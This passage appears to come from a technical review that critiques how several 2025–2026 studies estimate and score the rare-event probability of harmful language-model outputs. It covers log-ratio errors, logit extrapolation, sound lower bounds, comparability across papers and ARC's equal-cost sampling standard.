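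This result is harder to interpret because the measured rates treated as the truth are imprecise for the rarest risks. One harmful response in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, whose upper end is more than 200 times its lower end. Angell and colleagues also exclude queries with no harmful response in 10,000, because the log ratio would be undefined. For the safest model, Olmo 3 7B, this leaves only 56 of the 313 queries (17.9%).

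This exclusion selects cases by their outcome, which distorts the comparison. A query with a true risk of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful response in the large sample. If it does, its measured risk is at least one in 10,000, so a perfect estimate looks at least ten times too low. Otherwise, the query is excluded, and the test misses any overestimate of its risk.

The baseline's error also depends on an arbitrary floor. Angell and colleagues raise all estimates below 10⁻⁶ to that value. If plain sampling finds no unsafe outputs for a query with a true risk of 10⁻⁴, its estimate of zero is raised to 10⁻⁶ and counts as a hundredfold underestimate. With a floor of 10⁻⁴, the same estimate would count as exactly right. Wu and Hilton scored plain sampling more generously, using the best constant as its estimate. Including that constant as a baseline here would show how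 much of the gain comes from distinguishing risky queries from safe ones.

Some estimates are too small to check by sampling. For one query, the estimated risk for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which means an unsafe output would appear about once in 200 billion responses. A harmless-looking rewording of the query raised the estimate to 0.15%. Angell and colleagues checked rewordings with high estimates by plain sampling, and the results agreed with the estimates. This supports the higher estimates but not the figure of 5 × 10⁻¹².

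### Extrapolating from less safe variants

An evaluator can also use a less safe variant without weighting its responses. In logit path extrapolation, the evaluator mixes the logits of the original model and the variant in different proportions, measures how often each mixture produces unsafe outputs, and extends the trend to the original model alone. Suppose the rate is 10% when the original model makes up 60% of the mixture, 1% at 70% and 0.1% at 80%. If the pattern continues, the rate for the original model is 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

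The extrapolation works only if the trend continues through a region where the evaluator has no data. It will also miss failures that the less safe variant doesn't share. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million risk of a failure that becomes common in the mixtures and a one-in-100,000 risk of another that doesn't. The extrapolation gives about one in a million, but the total risk is eleven in a million.

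AUROC is a convenient way to score a method that estimates these probabilities, because the evaluator doesn't need to know the true probabilities precisely. The evaluator only has to separate prompts that produced an unsafe output in, say, 100,000 tries from those that didn't. But AUROC measures only how well the method ranks prompts, so a good score would justify using the method to decide which prompts to investigate, not adding up its estimates to predict how many unsafe outputs a deployment will produce.

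### Scoring a lower bound

When nobody can measure the true probability, a guaranteed bound may be more useful than an estimate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes lower bounds on the risk of a harmful response to a given prompt. The method searches through possible responses token by token, prioritizing those that seem likely to become harmful. Whenever it finds a harmful beginning, it adds the exact probability that the model writes that beginning to a running total. The search stops at each harmful beginning, so it never counts the same response twice, and the total can't exceed the true risk however poorly the search works.

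The guarantee requires that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This is true of the lists of forbidden words used in most of the experiments, but it would not be true of a judge that rates a response as safe if the model starts badly and then corrects itself. The bound also applies only to the stated sampling settings, including the limit on how many candidate tokens the model can choose from.

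Nazeri and colleagues compare their bounds with plain sampling at an equal budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling found nothing harmful, so its lower limit was always zero. In one setting with Llama 3.2 3B, the new lower bound was 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ and the upper limit from plain sampling was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times higher. The lower bound is still useful because it implies that if users sent that prompt ten million times, the chance of at least one harmful response would be at least 98.6%.

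Scoring such a bound as an estimate would be wrong. If the true risk is 10⁻⁴ and the lower bound is 10⁻⁷, the bound is correct, but its Itakura–Saito loss is about 992. A bound needs separate checks for validity and for closeness to the true risk. Zero is always a valid lower bound, so validity alone doesn't make a bound useful. Nazeri and colleagues can't report how close their bounds are because they don't know the true risks.

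An evaluator can rank guaranteed lower bounds, unlike estimates, without knowing the true probability. If two methods give valid lower bounds for the same prompt and settings, the higher one is better because it is closer to the true probability. The evaluator can't compare bounds from different settings this way. For a prompt about robbing a bank, the bound was 74 times higher at a temperature of 0.4 than at 1.0, but this doesn't mean that the risk was higher at 0.4. At higher temperatures the model spreads its probability over more versions of a response, so a search of fixed size may cover less of the total.

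A statistical limit, such as the upper limit from a sample with no unsafe outputs, needs a different check because it is allowed to fail occasionally. An evaluator would repeat the test many times on events with known probabilities and confirm that a 95% limit holds in at least 95% of the repetitions. Showing that a model is safe enough to release requires an upper limit, and a lower bound cannot substitute for it, however close it is to the true probability.

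### Can the results be compared?

| Work | Event | Source of the truth | Error measure | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A chosen token comes next | 4.3 billion inputs | Itakura–Saito loss after correction | Best constant |
| Parulekar and Liu | Same | Same | Several losses on raw estimates | Three of Wu and Hilton's methods |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest risk among n queries | Mostly exact sentence probabilities | Absolute log error | Bell curve fitted to all test queries |
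| Angell and colleagues | Harmful response to one query | 10,000 responses | Log ratio | Plain sampling |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Harmful response to one prompt | Unknown | None | Plain sampling |

Only two of the papers, Wu and Hilton's and Parulekar and Liu's, use the same events and ground-truth probabilities, and the correction means that their losses still aren't interchangeable. Jones and colleagues and Angell and colleagues use similar log errors, but for different tasks. Forecasting the riskiest of many unseen queries is harder than estimating the risk of a query that the evaluator can run.

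*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. A formula can check this, so no judge is needed. Dorman and colleagues similarly consider plain sampling the only directly comparable method, because the studies by Wu and Hilton and by Jones and colleagues address different questions.

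Efficiency gains over plain sampling aren't comparable across studies either, because they grow as the event becomes rarer. To see 100 unsafe outputs, plain sampling needs 10,000 outputs at a risk of 1% and a million at a risk of 0.01%. A method that always needs 1,000 outputs would therefore show a 10-fold gain at the higher risk and a 1,000-fold gain at the lower one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, reports a gain of up to 156-fold for estimating how often models fail at mathematics problems. That doesn't make its method better than one with a 20-fold gain on harmful responses.

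### Matching sampling at equal cost

Plain sampling is still the most natural common baseline, since anyone can use it and its error is known in advance. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns it into a formal standard. If an estimator takes as long to run as N model calls, its expected squared error should be no more than that of N random samples. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, that is

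p(1 − p) / N

ARC wants to meet this standard by reasoning from the model's structure instead of sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows they are independent can estimate the probability of the catastrophe as 10⁻¹⁸ from about three million samples, while direct sampling would take around 10¹⁸. ARC wants an algorithm that can use such structure even when it is too complicated for people to understand. ARC aims only to match sampling in the worst case, but expects to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. By the end of 2025, it had reported progress mainly on simpler problems, such as networks with random weights.

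The standard is too easy to meet for rare events if it is applied only at a single small budget. When p is one in a million and N is 65,536, sampling has an expected squared error of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², about fifteen times lower. It beats sampling whenever p is less than about 1/N, which is when operators need something better than sampling. ARC's version avoids this by requiring the estimator to match sampling at every budget. Once N is well above a million, sampling is accurate enough that always returning zero fails the test.

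An evaluator with a single budget can instead ask how many plain samples would give the same relative error. For a small risk, the typical relative error of plain sampling is 1/√(pN), so an estimator with a relative error of r is worth about

N = 1 / (p·r²)

plain samples. For example, an estimator that is typically 50% off at a risk of one in 10,000 is worth about 40,000 plain samples. If it used 1,000 responses, it saved a factor of 40. An estimator that always returns zero has a relative error of 100%, which makes it worth 10,000 plain samples at this risk, so the evaluator should still report zeros separately.

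The reported compute should include everything the estimator needs. MHIS made 50% more model calls than its nominal budget because it discarded its early steps, and MHIS and ITGIS also needed gradients, which plain sampling doesn't. Angell and colleagues had to construct a less safe version of each model, use a tenth of the queries to choose its settings, and compute how likely the original model was to write each response. An operator can reuse the setup for thousands of queries, but for a handful, sampling from the original model may take less compute.
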